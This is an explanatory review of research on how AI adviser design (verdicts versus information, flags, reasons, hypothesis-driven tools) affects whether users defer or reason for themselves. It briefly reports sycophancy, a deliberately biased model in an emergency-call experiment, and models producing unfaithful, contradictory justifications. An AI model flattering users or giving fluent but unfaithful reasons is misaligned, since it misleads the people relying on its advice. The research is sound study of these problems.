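# How the design of AI advisers shapes their users' reliance and reasoning, and whether design can be neutral

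## AI advice and the two ways a user can take it

An AI adviser is an AI system that a person consults before making their own decision or judgement. Examples include a hospital program that warns a doctor about a patient's blood results, an online service that proposes an investment portfolio, and a general chatbot when someone describes a family quarrel to it and asks what to do. In each case the person still decides. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a research review by Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024), distinguishes advisory AI, which supplies input and leaves the decision to the human, from "performative" AI, which acts by itself. The review defines advice as communication about the future with a real or apparent intent to guide what the decision-maker does.

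A design choice is anything about an AI adviser that its builders could have set differently. When a user asks a chatbot whether to accept a job in another city, it could reply with a verdict, a description of the two jobs, a list of options, a question, or a refusal to answer. It could give reasons or omit them, mention the cost of housing or leave it out, and sound certain or doubtful, warm or dry. It might also side with whatever the user already seemed to want. Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The interface could show a recommendation at once or only after the user had typed in their own view, and accepting it could take one click or several.

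Design only partly determines how people treat advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, sort the influences into features of the model (human-like language, sycophancy, expressions of certainty), features of the surrounding system (explanations, interface, added friction) and features of the user (such as experience, mental capacity and habits of thought). The makers control the model and the system, but not who uses them or how tired that person is.

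### Telling and showing

A user can take a piece of advice on trust or use it to see the evidence for themselves. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) illustrate the difference in *Rage against the authority machines* with two people, Sonja and Rahij, who are deciding whether to go for a walk. Rahij notices that it has started to rain. He can tell Sonja, who trusts him and takes his word for it, or he can point to the window so that she turns round and sees the rain. Either way, Sonja ends up with the same knowledge and the same reason to stay in.

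Taking Rahij's word is deference, which means believing or doing something because the adviser said so. Looking out of the window is reasoning for oneself, which means changing one's mind because of one's own judgement of the reasons or evidence, whoever supplied them. Landes and colleagues call this "inspiration", because the speaker prompts a thought that the listener completes.

The difference shows when the adviser turns out to be unreliable. Suppose Sonja learns that Rahij invents weather reports for fun. She loses her grounds for thinking that it is raining only if she took his word for it instead of looking for herself. Even a worthless remark can prompt someone to reason for herself. In another of Landes and colleagues' examples, Sonja is a biologist and Rahij greets her in the corridor with their standing joke, that she has botched the statistics in her new paper. She knows he is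 joking but thinks back over the draft anyway and finds a real mistake. In the same way, a user can learn something from a language model that has no expertise and no beliefs, provided that the user does the checking.

Nobody could live without deference, though. The philosopher Jonathan Matheson says it is appropriate to defer to a botanist about whether a tree is an elm, or to a chemist about the structure of glucose. Some facts are impossible to check in person, such as the name of the last Byzantine emperor. Others, such as why the sky is blue, would take years of studying physics to work out.

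AI systems now outperform human experts at a growing number of tasks, so it may be rational to defer to them on more questions. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) considers how much weight users should give these systems. It defends a "total evidence" view, on which users add the system's output to the rest of what they know and do not let it replace that knowledge. One claimed advantage of this view is that it keeps users engaged, so that they do not lose their own expertise.

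### Why moral questions may be different

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, the philosopher Robert Howell (2012) imagined a companion app to Google Maps that gives the correct answer when a user types in a moral question. He thought that even if the app were perfectly reliable, something would be amiss with a person who simply deferred to it. Many philosophers share this intuition but disagree about what explains it.

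One explanation is that deference passes on knowledge without understanding. In *Moral Testimony*, a survey of the debate, Hills (2013) describes understanding why something is right or wrong as a set of abilities. A person who has it can follow someone else's explanation, give one in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in a similar but not identical case. In Howell's example, a user learns from the app that it is wrong to cause pain to animals that cannot reason. Without understanding why, the user may not see the connection when asked next about animals that have no conception of themselves, and so have to consult the app again.

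A related argument concerns motive. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one from duty and the other from self-interest, and held that only the dutiful one's action has moral worth. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives correct change because someone told her it was right. She means well, but on Hills's view her action also lacks moral worth, because she did not choose it for the reasons that make it right. Howell disagrees, arguing that a person can learn from a priest that lying is wrong and afterwards tell the truth because lying is wrong, with the priest playing no further part in the motive. He worries instead about character, because a belief taken from someone else may not connect with the person's feelings, intuitions and other convictions. For example, someone could know on good authority that they ought to give to the needy and feel no inclination to do it.

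Landes and colleagues, following the philosopher Shannon Vallor, also fear that users will lose skill in moral judgement, just as people who always navigate by satellite get worse at finding their way. A user who has only ever followed instructions will be no better at deciding without the adviser, and may be worse. The analogy between navigation and morals is thin evidence, but researchers could measure whether such a loss occurs.

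The case for moral deference begins with people whose judgement is poor. Hills recounts Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is sincerely opposed to sexism but bad at recognising it. When women he knows call a man sexist and Peter cannot see why, Jones thinks Peter should take their word for it. Children have to start by deferring. *Moral Deference*, a paper in defence of the practice, argues more generally that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of doing wrong, so consulting and obeying a moral expert is sometimes admirable and even obligatory. Paulina Sliwa, another defender, argues that deference seems wrong because of other features of the stock examples. These involve people who are ignorant of basic moral truths, questions so disputed that no one could identify a reliable source, or people who seem to be dodging responsibility. She sees nothing wrong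 with deference when those features are absent.

Separating single decisions from habits greatly reduces this disagreement. Howell grants that someone who can learn the right answer only by deferring should almost always defer, because otherwise they risk acting wrongly. His objection concerns what the person lacks, or comes to lack. Hills likewise concludes that some people should practise judging for themselves, while others would do better to find someone reliable and do as that person says. Both positions depend on the adviser getting moral questions right. If a user has no good reason to believe it does, the argument for deferring to avoid acting wrongly is much weaker.

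### How deference and reasoning mix

In practice a user often does some of each. Advice may prompt a belief that the user's own reasons later sustain, and for Howell what matters is what sustains the belief. A woman might stop lending money to her brother because a chatbot advised it, then see for herself a week later that the loans were harming him. She deferred to the chatbot at first but no longer does.

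A person can also combine the two within a single question. Someone wondering whether to eat meat may take a biologist's word on whether fish feel pain, then do the moral weighing alone. Howell regards deference about the facts that bear on a moral question as largely harmless. He is more troubled when people let someone else weigh values they already hold, and most troubled when they take the values themselves from someone else. He also distinguishes acting on advice from believing it, since a man can wear the shirt his wife recommends without forming any view about whether it suits him. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* goes further and argues that testimony itself can be a source of moral understanding when speaker and hearer work on the question together.

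Most replies contain a verdict and reasons, and a user may accept either without the other. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested which of the two people look for in an adviser. Its 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation. Three chatbots replied to each dilemma. One recommended the option the participant's values favoured and argued from those values, another recommended the same option for different reasons, and the third used the participant's values to argue for the opposite option. When choosing which chatbot to ask for advice, participants most often picked the one that argued from their values for the opposite option (40% of choices).

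That preference weakened when participants imagined giving the chatbots new tasks, and the share who wanted none of the chatbots rose from 12% for consultation to 38% for letting a chatbot act on their behalf. The result is suggestive, but Park and colleagues inferred each person's favoured option from questionnaire scores, so some participants may have agreed with the "opposite" verdict. Still, it fits the idea that people who want advice often want material for their own reasoning.

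### What people ask chatbots for

Actual requests to chatbots look less reflective. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied how people ask large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) subjective personal questions. They separated requests that treat the model as an oracle, by asking for an interpretation, judgement, decision or finished personal message, from requests for material the user will work with. They found four tasks in which this difference arises.

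| What the user is doing | Oracle request | Alternative request |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: does this text mean she is upset? | Contextualizer: what are some ways to read this text? |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: was my manager unfair to me? | Deliberator: what bears on whether the criticism was fair? |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: what should my fitness goals be? | Strategist: how might I go about choosing fitness goals? |
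| Expressing oneself | Ghost-writer: write a text cancelling dinner | Editor: make my draft warmer |

A language model then sorted users' messages into these eight roles or none, agreeing with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Cheng and colleagues ran it on about 68,000 public prompts from WildChat, which covers April 2023 to May 2024, and the much smaller ThoughtTrace, from 2026. When people wanted to understand someone or to judge right and wrong, over 90% of their prompts in each collection were oracle requests. The share was about 45% when they were choosing what to do.

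In the public WildChat prompts, the share of oracle use stayed level over the thirteen months. Among personal questions, however, the proportion of requests for interpretation and evaluation grew, while the proportion of requests for strategy shrank. ThoughtTrace is a snapshot, so it cannot show a trend.

The evidence of a rise comes from 52 people who donated their chat histories, which contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Among their personal questions, the odds that a message was an oracle request rose by 40% a year. For someone who started at 50%, that would mean a rise to about 58% in a year. Oracle requests stayed flat as a share of all messages, partly because these people asked for less ghost-writing. But the number of messages they sent roughly doubled each year, so the number of oracle requests grew quickly.

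Before seeing the analysis, the donors ranked the roles by how often they used them, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. As a group, they ranked decision-maker third, when it was first, and deliberator second, when it was second to last. Some of the gap may be because the donors and the classifier understood the roles differently, though 92% of donors agreed afterwards that the report on their use was accurate. Twenty-three said they used AI more than they would like, and 19 said they meant to make fewer oracle requests. The donors are not typical users, because Cheng and colleagues recruited people who already used chatbots for personal matters and had at least 50 past conversations.

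How a chatbot behaves seems to affect how people address it. Cheng and colleagues also analysed a three-week trial in which 1,015 people talked to a chatbot that flattered them, one that contradicted them, or a balanced one that did neither. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot and 5.5% to the contradicting one, against 4.4% for the balanced one. The difference is small, but the trial assigned people to chatbots at random, so a taste for flattery among some users is unlikely to explain it.

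A user who makes an oracle request does not necessarily defer to the answer. People sometimes toss a coin over a hard choice and realize what they wanted when the result disappoints them, and someone may use a chatbot's answer to "should I leave him?" in the same way. Cheng and colleagues counted questions but did not observe what people did with the answers.

### Reliance and the weight of advice

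To study what people do with answers, researchers measure reliance. Reliance is behaviour, as Ibrahim and colleagues stress, and differs from trust, which is an attitude: a person in a hurry may follow advice that they do not much trust. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines a person's level of reliance as a probability,

$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}],$$

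where $a$ is the person's final choice, $y^{AI}$ the AI's recommendation and $y^{H}$ the human's own. The condition after the bar restricts the count to cases of disagreement, because when both recommend the same thing the final choice reveals nothing about whom the person followed. Over-reliance is following advice when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these things, pairs it with under-reliance, the rejection of advice that is correct.

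When the answer is a number, experimenters can measure by how much someone moved. The participant makes an estimate, sees the adviser's estimate, and gives a final one. The weight of advice is then

$$\frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}.$$

The weight of advice measures how far a user moves from their first estimate towards the advice. Zero means that the user ignored the advice and 1 that they adopted it entirely. Suppose a user guesses that a plumber will charge 100 pounds for a repair, a chatbot estimates 140, and the user settles on 130. The weight of advice is (130 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 30/40 = 0.75.

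That is a high figure. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. They found that people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when the adviser sounded expert. Averaging two independent, well-meant estimates usually beats relying on one, so people tend to give advice less weight than they should.

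An average can hide different behaviour. Someone who ignores the advice in 70% of cases and copies it in the other 30% has a mean weight of 0.3, the same as someone who always moves three tenths of the way towards it. To avoid this problem, Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, had 89 people make many near-identical judgements about the proportions of coloured dots on a screen, with a machine's recommendation after each. They analysed each person separately and found that most did something close to averaging. Their results describe in detail how people's judgements moved, but do not reveal the thinking behind those movements.

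The weight of advice does not show whether a user deferred to the advice or reasoned from it. In the repair bill example, one user moves from 100 to 130 pounds because she supposes that chatbots know more about prices than she does, though not everything. Another reads in the same reply that plumbers charge a call-out fee, realises that he forgot it, finds that the local fee is 30 pounds, and adds it. Both score 0.75. But if the chatbot turned out to have made up its recommended figure, she would have cause to go back towards 100, while he could stay at 130. To distinguish the two users, an experimenter has to vary the chatbot's reasons as well as its recommendation.

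The score also doesn't depend on whether the advice was good. Both users were right to move if the bill comes to 135 pounds and moved away from the truth if it comes to 100, but the weight is 0.75 either way. Researchers can measure over-reliance only when there is a right answer to compare with, and a question like whether to leave a partner may not have one. For such questions, they may be able to assess only how the user arrived at an answer.

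Landes and colleagues claim that the design of a moral adviser "is not neutral", because it can influence how users relate to the adviser. They contrast an "authority machine", which issues moral directives for users to follow to the letter, with an "inspiration machine", whose output helps users to make up their own minds, and they favour advisers that ask questions. Their claim about design is not specific to morals. Applied to AI advisers in general, it means that makers who choose the form, reasons, content, tone, timing and effort of advice also influence whether people defer to it or think it through.

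## Telling the user what to do versus describing the situation

An AI adviser gives directive advice when it tells the user what to do, and suggestive advice when it offers information, options or questions and leaves the conclusion to the user. Suppose a parent writes that her four-year-old has had a fever for five days. A chatbot could reply "take her to a doctor today", or that childhood fevers usually pass sooner and a long one sometimes needs treatment. Either reply may lead the parent to take her child to a doctor, but she can follow the first simply because the chatbot said so, while the second leaves her to work out for herself that she should go.

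Both replies could rest on the same medical knowledge, so an experimenter can study the difference by keeping the system's judgement fixed and changing only how it is presented. Researchers often call directive advice "prescriptive" or "recommendation-driven", and advice that gives only facts or risks "descriptive".

### Instructions and warning flags

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment with a deliberately biased version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They created the bias by training the model further on only 2,000 short example sentences. The resulting model was much more likely to suggest sending the police when the person in trouble was African-American or Muslim. For comparison, they used an unbiased model that suggested sending the police equally often whatever the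 person's race or religion.

The participants were 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada and 516 non-experts recruited through social media and university email lists. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, all about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or contact the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent. The man's race and religion were varied at random, so one participant might read about a white man and another about an African-American man in the same emergency.

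One group of participants decided without any AI. The other four groups saw output from the biased or the unbiased model, presented as either an instruction or a flag. The instruction read, for example, "our model thinks you should call for police help". The flag read "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", and it appeared only when the model's output favoured police over medical help.

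Adam and colleagues report odds ratios, which compare the odds of calling the police in two situations. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If someone would call the police about a white man 20% of the time, the odds are 1 to 4. An odds ratio of 1.54 for African-American men would then mean calling the police about them roughly 28% of the time. Asterisks in the table mark ratios that differ significantly from 1.

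| Effect on the odds of calling the police | No AI | Biased model, instruction | Biased model, flag | Unbiased model, instruction | Unbiased model, flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: man is African-American | 0.84 | 1.54* | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Clinicians: man is Muslim | 0.85 | 1.49* | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Clinicians: model favours police | – | 2.82* | 0.87 | 2.74* | 1.57* |
| Non-experts: man is African-American | 1.10 | 1.55* | 1.02 | 0.89 | 1.14 |
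| Non-experts: man is Muslim | 0.73 | 1.72* | 0.83 | 1.07 | 0.78 |
| Non-experts: model favours police | – | 3.82* | 0.99 | 2.87* | 1.18 |

Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a significant racial or religious bias. Instructions from the biased model made both groups more likely to send the police to African-American and Muslim men, and clinical experience did little to prevent this. When the same model's output was a flag, no significant bias appeared.

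However, a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not prove that the groups differ. A rough comparison of the published confidence intervals suggests that replacing the instruction with a flag did affect how participants treated Muslim men. The difference for African-American men is smaller and could be due to chance.

The flags also weakened the unbiased model's influence. An instruction from that model to call the police multiplied non-experts' odds of doing so by 2.87, while a flag multiplied them by 1.18, which is statistically indistinguishable from no influence. For someone who would otherwise call the police 20% of the time, the instruction would raise the probability to 42% and the flag to 23%. A hotline that replaced instructions with flags as a precaution against bias would lose most of an unbiased model's influence on non-expert staff.

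Non-experts given flags paid little attention to either model. Clinicians did somewhat better, still giving some weight to the unbiased model's flags (1.57) and ignoring the biased model's (0.87). Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model favoured the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, the flags left clinicians able to tell a sound adviser from an unsound one.

The experiment did not score decisions as right or wrong, so it shows whether race and religion affected people's choices but not whether anyone chose well. The two formats also differed in more than how directive they were. When the model favoured medical help, one format gave an explicit instruction and the other gave no message, which is easy to overlook. Adam and colleagues themselves point out that they stated race and religion directly in the text (one summary mentioned that the man had not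 been drinking because he was a practising Muslim). A name, an accent or a photograph might have triggered prejudices that the plain statement did not, so the participants may have been less even-handed to begin with than the results suggest.

### When the advice is nearly always right

How much a user loses by getting a flag instead of an instruction depends on how good the advice is. Chess is useful for measuring this because programs play far better than any human and can score every move. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* summarises an experiment in which about 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles, played full games. In some games, the program revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only marked those moments as important, and in the rest the players had no help.

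Players did best at the critical moment when the program revealed the move, but they made more mistakes and took longer to decide over the moves that followed. Players who were told only that the moment was critical improved less on that move but played better afterwards. Both kinds of help were better than none. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of a revealed move from the alert alone, while weaker players benefited less from the alert and often needed more explicit support.

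The researchers think that a revealed move interrupts a player's train of thought and reduces effort. One participant admitted to becoming lazy and trusting the program without calculating. The later mistakes may instead come from a lack of understanding, because the best move in a position may lead to a game that the player would never have chosen. If so, a short explanation of the idea behind the move might prevent some of them.

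It also matters that the alerts contained valuable information. A strong player who learns that a position is critical knows there is something to look for, and nobody tells them this in an ordinary game. An alert would be worth much less if the program raised it at random. Some decisions also leave no time to look. INSEAD Knowledge gives the example of a pilot who must respond immediately to an alert recommending a change of course to avoid a collision.

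### Evidence without a recommendation

A flag gives the user little to reason from. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes a fuller alternative called hypothesis-driven decision support, or "evaluative AI". He introduces it with two imaginary friends, both with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what he thinks is right and why, even when he is unsure. Prudence asks what you are proposing and gives you the evidence for and against it and any alternative you raise, but she never gives you an answer. Miller thinks most AI decision tools are built like Bluster. Adding an explanation to a recommendation doesn't change this, because the explanation supports the option the machine has already picked and is little help to a user who favours another.

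In hypothesis-driven support, the user chooses which hypothesis to examine, and the system supplies the evidence for and against it. Miller sketches a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely, without ranking them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's position on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis, and its asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against it. The doctor can then run the same check on melanoma before deciding.

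Miller bases his case for this design on how people make good decisions. Experts usually begin with a hunch and then look for evidence that would confirm or refute it. He cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then tried to prove themselves wrong made the best decisions. Miller argues that a single recommendation could encourage users to fix on one idea, whereas evidence against their own idea helps them test it.

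Miller recommends the design for fairly rare decisions with serious consequences, where an accountable person has time to explore. When an organisation has to make thousands of decisions quickly, recommendations may work better. Miller also concedes that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence will probably take more effort than accepting an answer. The tool also doesn't help users work out how much each outcome matters to them, which is often the hardest part of a personal decision. Although it makes no recommendation, it still guides the doctor by highlighting only three of the seven diagnoses. If the true diagnosis is one of the other four, the doctor may never examine it.

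Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built and tested a version of this design (XAI stands for "explainable AI"). It uses a quantity called the weight of evidence, which in its standard form is

$$\text{woe}(h : e) = \log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)},$$

where $h$ is the hypothesis and $e$ a piece of evidence. The fraction compares how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. To take invented figures, if 40% of basal cell carcinomas bleed and 10% of other lesions do, bleeding has a weight of log(0.4/0.1), or about 1.39 in natural logarithms. If itching is half as common in basal cell carcinomas as in other lesions, its weight is log(0.5), or about −0.69. Positive numbers support the hypothesis and negative numbers count against it, so the system can show the user both.

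Le and colleagues compared the hypothesis-driven design with one that gave recommendations and one that only explained the AI's reasoning. People decided more accurately with the hypothesis-driven design than with either alternative, and they relied on the AI less. They were slightly more likely than people who received recommendations to reject the AI when it was right. Adam and colleagues found the same kind of loss with flags, but here the gain in accuracy outweighed it.

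### Equal accuracy, different errors

Two groups of people can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. Consider a fraud investigator who has to judge 200 people, of whom 100 are guilty and 100 are innocent. In signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no judgements, correctly accusing a guilty person is a hit and accusing an innocent one is a false alarm. The theory uses the hit rate $H$ and the false alarm rate $F$ to separate the investigator's skill from their willingness to accuse:

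$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -0.5\,[Z(H) + Z(F)].$$

The function $Z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so $Z(0.5) = 0$, $Z(0.8) = 0.84$ and $Z(0.2) = -0.84$. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the investigator distinguishes guilty from innocent people. The criterion, $c$, measures the evidence threshold, or how much evidence a person requires before saying yes. A positive $c$ means a strict threshold and a negative $c$ a lenient one.

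Suppose the investigator scores 80% hits and 20% false alarms. Then $d' = 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68$ and $c = 0$. After switching to a new AI tool, the investigator scores 88% hits and 31% false alarms. Since $Z(0.88) = 1.17$ and $Z(0.31) = -0.50$, $d'$ is now 1.67 and $c$ is −0.34. Skill has barely changed, and accuracy has fallen only slightly, from 160 of the 200 people judged correctly (80%) to 157 (78.5%). But the investigator now misses 12 guilty people instead of 20, and accuses 31 innocent people instead of 20.

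Whether that is a change for the worse depends on how bad each mistake is and how common guilt is. If $p$ is the proportion of people who are guilty, $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a miss, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'} \ln \frac{(1-p)\,C_F}{p\,C_M}.$$

If there are as many guilty people as innocent ones and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best threshold is 0. If accusing an innocent person is three times as bad as missing a guilty one, the best threshold for this investigator rises to about 0.65. The investigator should then accept missing more guilty people in order to accuse fewer innocent ones, so the new tool would have moved the threshold the wrong way.

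Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures to test whether recommendations change people's evidence thresholds. Their 290 participants, recruited online in the United Kingdom, judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. The sets contained misleading words that seemed to fit together. Participants did ten rounds with feedback and ten without. Some had no AI, and the rest had one of four interfaces that used outputs from the language model GPT-4, which the researchers had calibrated to be right 70% of the time.

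Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did sensitivity. The thresholds did.

| What the interface offered | Change in $c$ compared with no AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| A recommendation | −0.19 | .002 |
| A recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 | < .001 |
| A recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 | < .001 |
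| Tools for exploring the evidence, with no recommendation | −0.09 | .137 |

All three interfaces with a recommendation made people more willing to say that a theme was present, and the effect was largest when the AI also explained its recommendation. Participants who received recommendations, with or without an explanation, also lowered their thresholds for saying a theme was present between the practice and test rounds. Participants who had no AI, or who explored the evidence without a recommendation, did not.

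Benk and Miller's figures don't establish their claim that the hypothesis-driven interface kept thresholds similar to those of people without AI. The experiment did not detect a difference (p = .137), but it did not rule one out either. With a standard error of 0.06, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.21 to 0.03, which includes both zero and −0.19, the change that a bare recommendation produced.

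People without AI had an estimated baseline $c$ of 1.16, which is very strict. Subtracting even the largest change leaves 0.82, so participants with recommendations were more lenient than people without AI but still leaned towards saying no. We can't tell from a word puzzle which threshold was better.

It is also unclear what lowered the measured threshold. People this strict answer yes well under half the time when half the themes are real. If GPT-4 answered yes more often than they did, participants could have lowered their measured $c$ just by copying some of its answers, without changing how much evidence they required from the words. Some movement towards the AI's answer is also reasonable. If a system is right 70% of the time whether or not the theme is present, its "yes" multiplies the odds that the theme is there by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, so a sensible user should need less support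 from the words after a "yes" and more after a "no". Measuring how far participants deferred would require comparing their answers after correct and incorrect recommendations in each direction.

Benk and Miller also report that expertise gave no protection. Age and knowledge of the task predicted how well people could detect a theme but not where they set their threshold. However, the "experts" were lay people who knew more about this type of puzzle, not professional investigators or doctors, so the evidence about professionals is indirect. Adam and colleagues provide a better test because they studied clinicians, who did follow biased instructions, although deciding whether to call the police is not strictly a medical question.

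Participants who explored the evidence through the hypothesis-driven interface spent an average of 48.5 seconds on each judgement, compared with 28.9 seconds for those given only a recommendation, but were no more accurate overall. Their sensitivity improved more between practice and test than any other group's, which may mean they were learning to do the task better. Ten test rounds are too few to show whether this advantage would grow. Le and colleagues did find that a hypothesis-driven design improved accuracy, so the extra effort probably improves accuracy on some tasks and not others.

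### How information alone changes a decision

An adviser that makes no recommendation can still influence what people do. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, examined how this happens among doctors treating sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. They describe an AI interface as a collection of "reasoning cues", meaning separate pieces of information that can each affect a person's thinking. They designed eight of these:

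- features that the patient shares with similar patients
- features that are unusual for such a patient
- a risk score
- whether the risk differs under a particular treatment
- how often other doctors chose that treatment for similar patients
- whether most doctors agreed on one course of action
- the mere mention of a treatment
- a recommended treatment

Twenty-five doctors in specialist training thought aloud as they worked through four real cases, three with different AI interfaces and one without AI. One patient was a man in his seventies who may have had too much fluid in his body. Every AI interface for his case mentioned diuretics, which remove fluid, but each gave different information about these drugs. Of the 19 doctors who saw one of these interfaces, 12 considered giving diuretics and 9 went on to do so. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. One doctor said they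 would probably have watched and waited, but found the idea reasonable once it had come up.

The comparison group had only six people, so these numbers are a poor guide to the size of the effect. But the doctors described how it happened. Seeing the option on the screen made them think about it, and they then looked for reasons in Richard's chart. This is close to what Landes and colleagues call inspiration. The AI did influence the doctors, but one who later learned that it was unreliable could still justify the decision from the chart.

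Information could also lead doctors away from what the AI would have advised. In another case, an interface highlighted a patient's history of heart valve disease, which is a reason to be careful with fluids, but the case notes mentioned a recent scan that showed no current disease. Four of the five doctors who saw this cue spent extra time on the contradiction, concluded that the valve problem was over and felt able to give more fluid. This bolder treatment was the opposite of what the model would have recommended. None of the six doctors without AI gave this patient more than a litre.

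Other cues worked more like social pressure. Several doctors reconsidered a plan when they saw that hardly any colleagues had chosen it for similar patients. One was inclined to stop fluids and give diuretics, noticed that "pretty much nobody did that", and began looking for other ways to deal with the excess fluid. Colleagues' choices are evidence if they had good reasons for them, but the interface showed only how often they had made each choice, so doctors could not check the reasons. A doctor who changes a plan on this basis is partly deferring, even though the AI recommended nothing.

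Some of the interfaces blurred the line between describing and directing, because a description that supports only one sensible conclusion leaves the user little to decide. One showed the predicted risk of death under whichever treatment the doctor selected and highlighted any significant difference from the alternatives. A doctor who clicks through the options and finds one with a clearly lower risk has, in effect, found the model's recommendation. The researchers acknowledge this and count a treatment as recommended if its risk score stands out. One participant chose diuretics because the AI seemed to be suggesting them.

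The doctors' preferences also depended on the stage they had reached. They valued help with discretionary decisions, such as how much fluid to give, more than help with steps that hospital guidelines already settled. Several wanted to form their own impression of the patient before seeing what the AI had noticed. Others were frustrated by options that no reasonable doctor would consider. More information therefore does not always give the user more freedom, because irrelevant options take time to dismiss.

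### Which kind of advice people want

In *Autonomy or Guidance*, Wiesenfeld and Nov asked members of the public which form of advice they preferred. The study compared four designs in a health scenario and a finance scenario. Two designs focused on outcomes, a third, "complete agency", gave only information, and the fourth, "guided agency", gave information and a recommendation. In both scenarios people rejected designs that restricted their autonomy. They preferred information alone from an AI but information with a recommendation from a human expert.

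People may prefer bare information from AI partly because they want to keep decisions for themselves, but that alone would also lead them to object to recommendations from humans. They may also trust a human expert's judgement more, or think that making recommendations is part of a doctor's job but not a machine's. The preference could then weaken as people come to see AI systems as experts. The blog post *People want recommendations from human experts, but "just the facts" from AI* quotes Wiesenfeld and Nov on related research, in which people were more likely to follow advice from a human than from an AI, but the gap nearly disappeared when the AI had human-like qualities. Makers might therefore be able to change which kind of advice people find acceptable by giving an AI such qualities, without changing the advice.

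Miller found a similar preference when he asked more than 100 people at a talk to choose between his two imaginary friends, and only three wanted Bluster. But both characters were hypothetical, and the audience did not have to do the work that Prudence demands. In practice people often ask for a verdict, and Cheng and colleagues found that this use of chatbots as oracles grew between 2023 and 2026. They point out that ancient oracles were hard to reach and gave ambiguous answers that people had to interpret themselves. A chatbot is always available and can spare users that interpretation.

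Wiesenfeld and Nov ask whether an AI system should follow the preferences people state in hypothetical scenarios or those their behaviour reveals. Neither necessarily identifies the advice that would help them most. A person may ask for a verdict because they are tired, or say they want only information because that sounds more responsible. The chess players' results suggest that a user's expertise is a better guide, since strong players could make good use of a bare alert but weaker players could not.

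A clear opinion from a chatbot does not always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a decision about a donation after discussing it with a chatbot or another person, or without advice. The chatbots shared more facts than the human advisers, and they stated opinions and justified their recommendations more often. Participants also judged them more rational, trustworthy and convincing, but donations did not differ significantly between the groups. The experiment did not compare directive with descriptive chatbots, so it cannot isolate the effect of giving an opinion. But someone deciding how much of their money to give away may already know what they want to do, whereas a volunteer reading about a stranger in a crisis has much less basis for a decision.

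## Giving reasons with the advice

When someone asks a chatbot whether to take a job in another city, it usually makes a recommendation and argues for it in several sentences. A user who reads only "turn it down" can either trust the chatbot or ignore it. If the chatbot adds that the salary will not cover the higher rents, the user can look up the rents and discard the advice if the salary would cover them. Giving reasons could therefore lead users to reason about the advice instead of deferring to it.

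Users may take an explanation as a sign of competence and never examine it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons this could happen. People may judge an explanation by its fluency instead of making the effort to engage with it. They may also assume that a system is trustworthy just because it explains itself. Some mistakes are also hard to spot without knowing the subject.

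A fluent argument is a poor guide to whether an answer is right, because a language model can argue for either side of a question. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". The models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, with a superficially coherent argument each time. Users can still learn from an argument by checking it, but the mere existence of a good argument is very weak evidence for the answer.

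### Three experiments on moral advice

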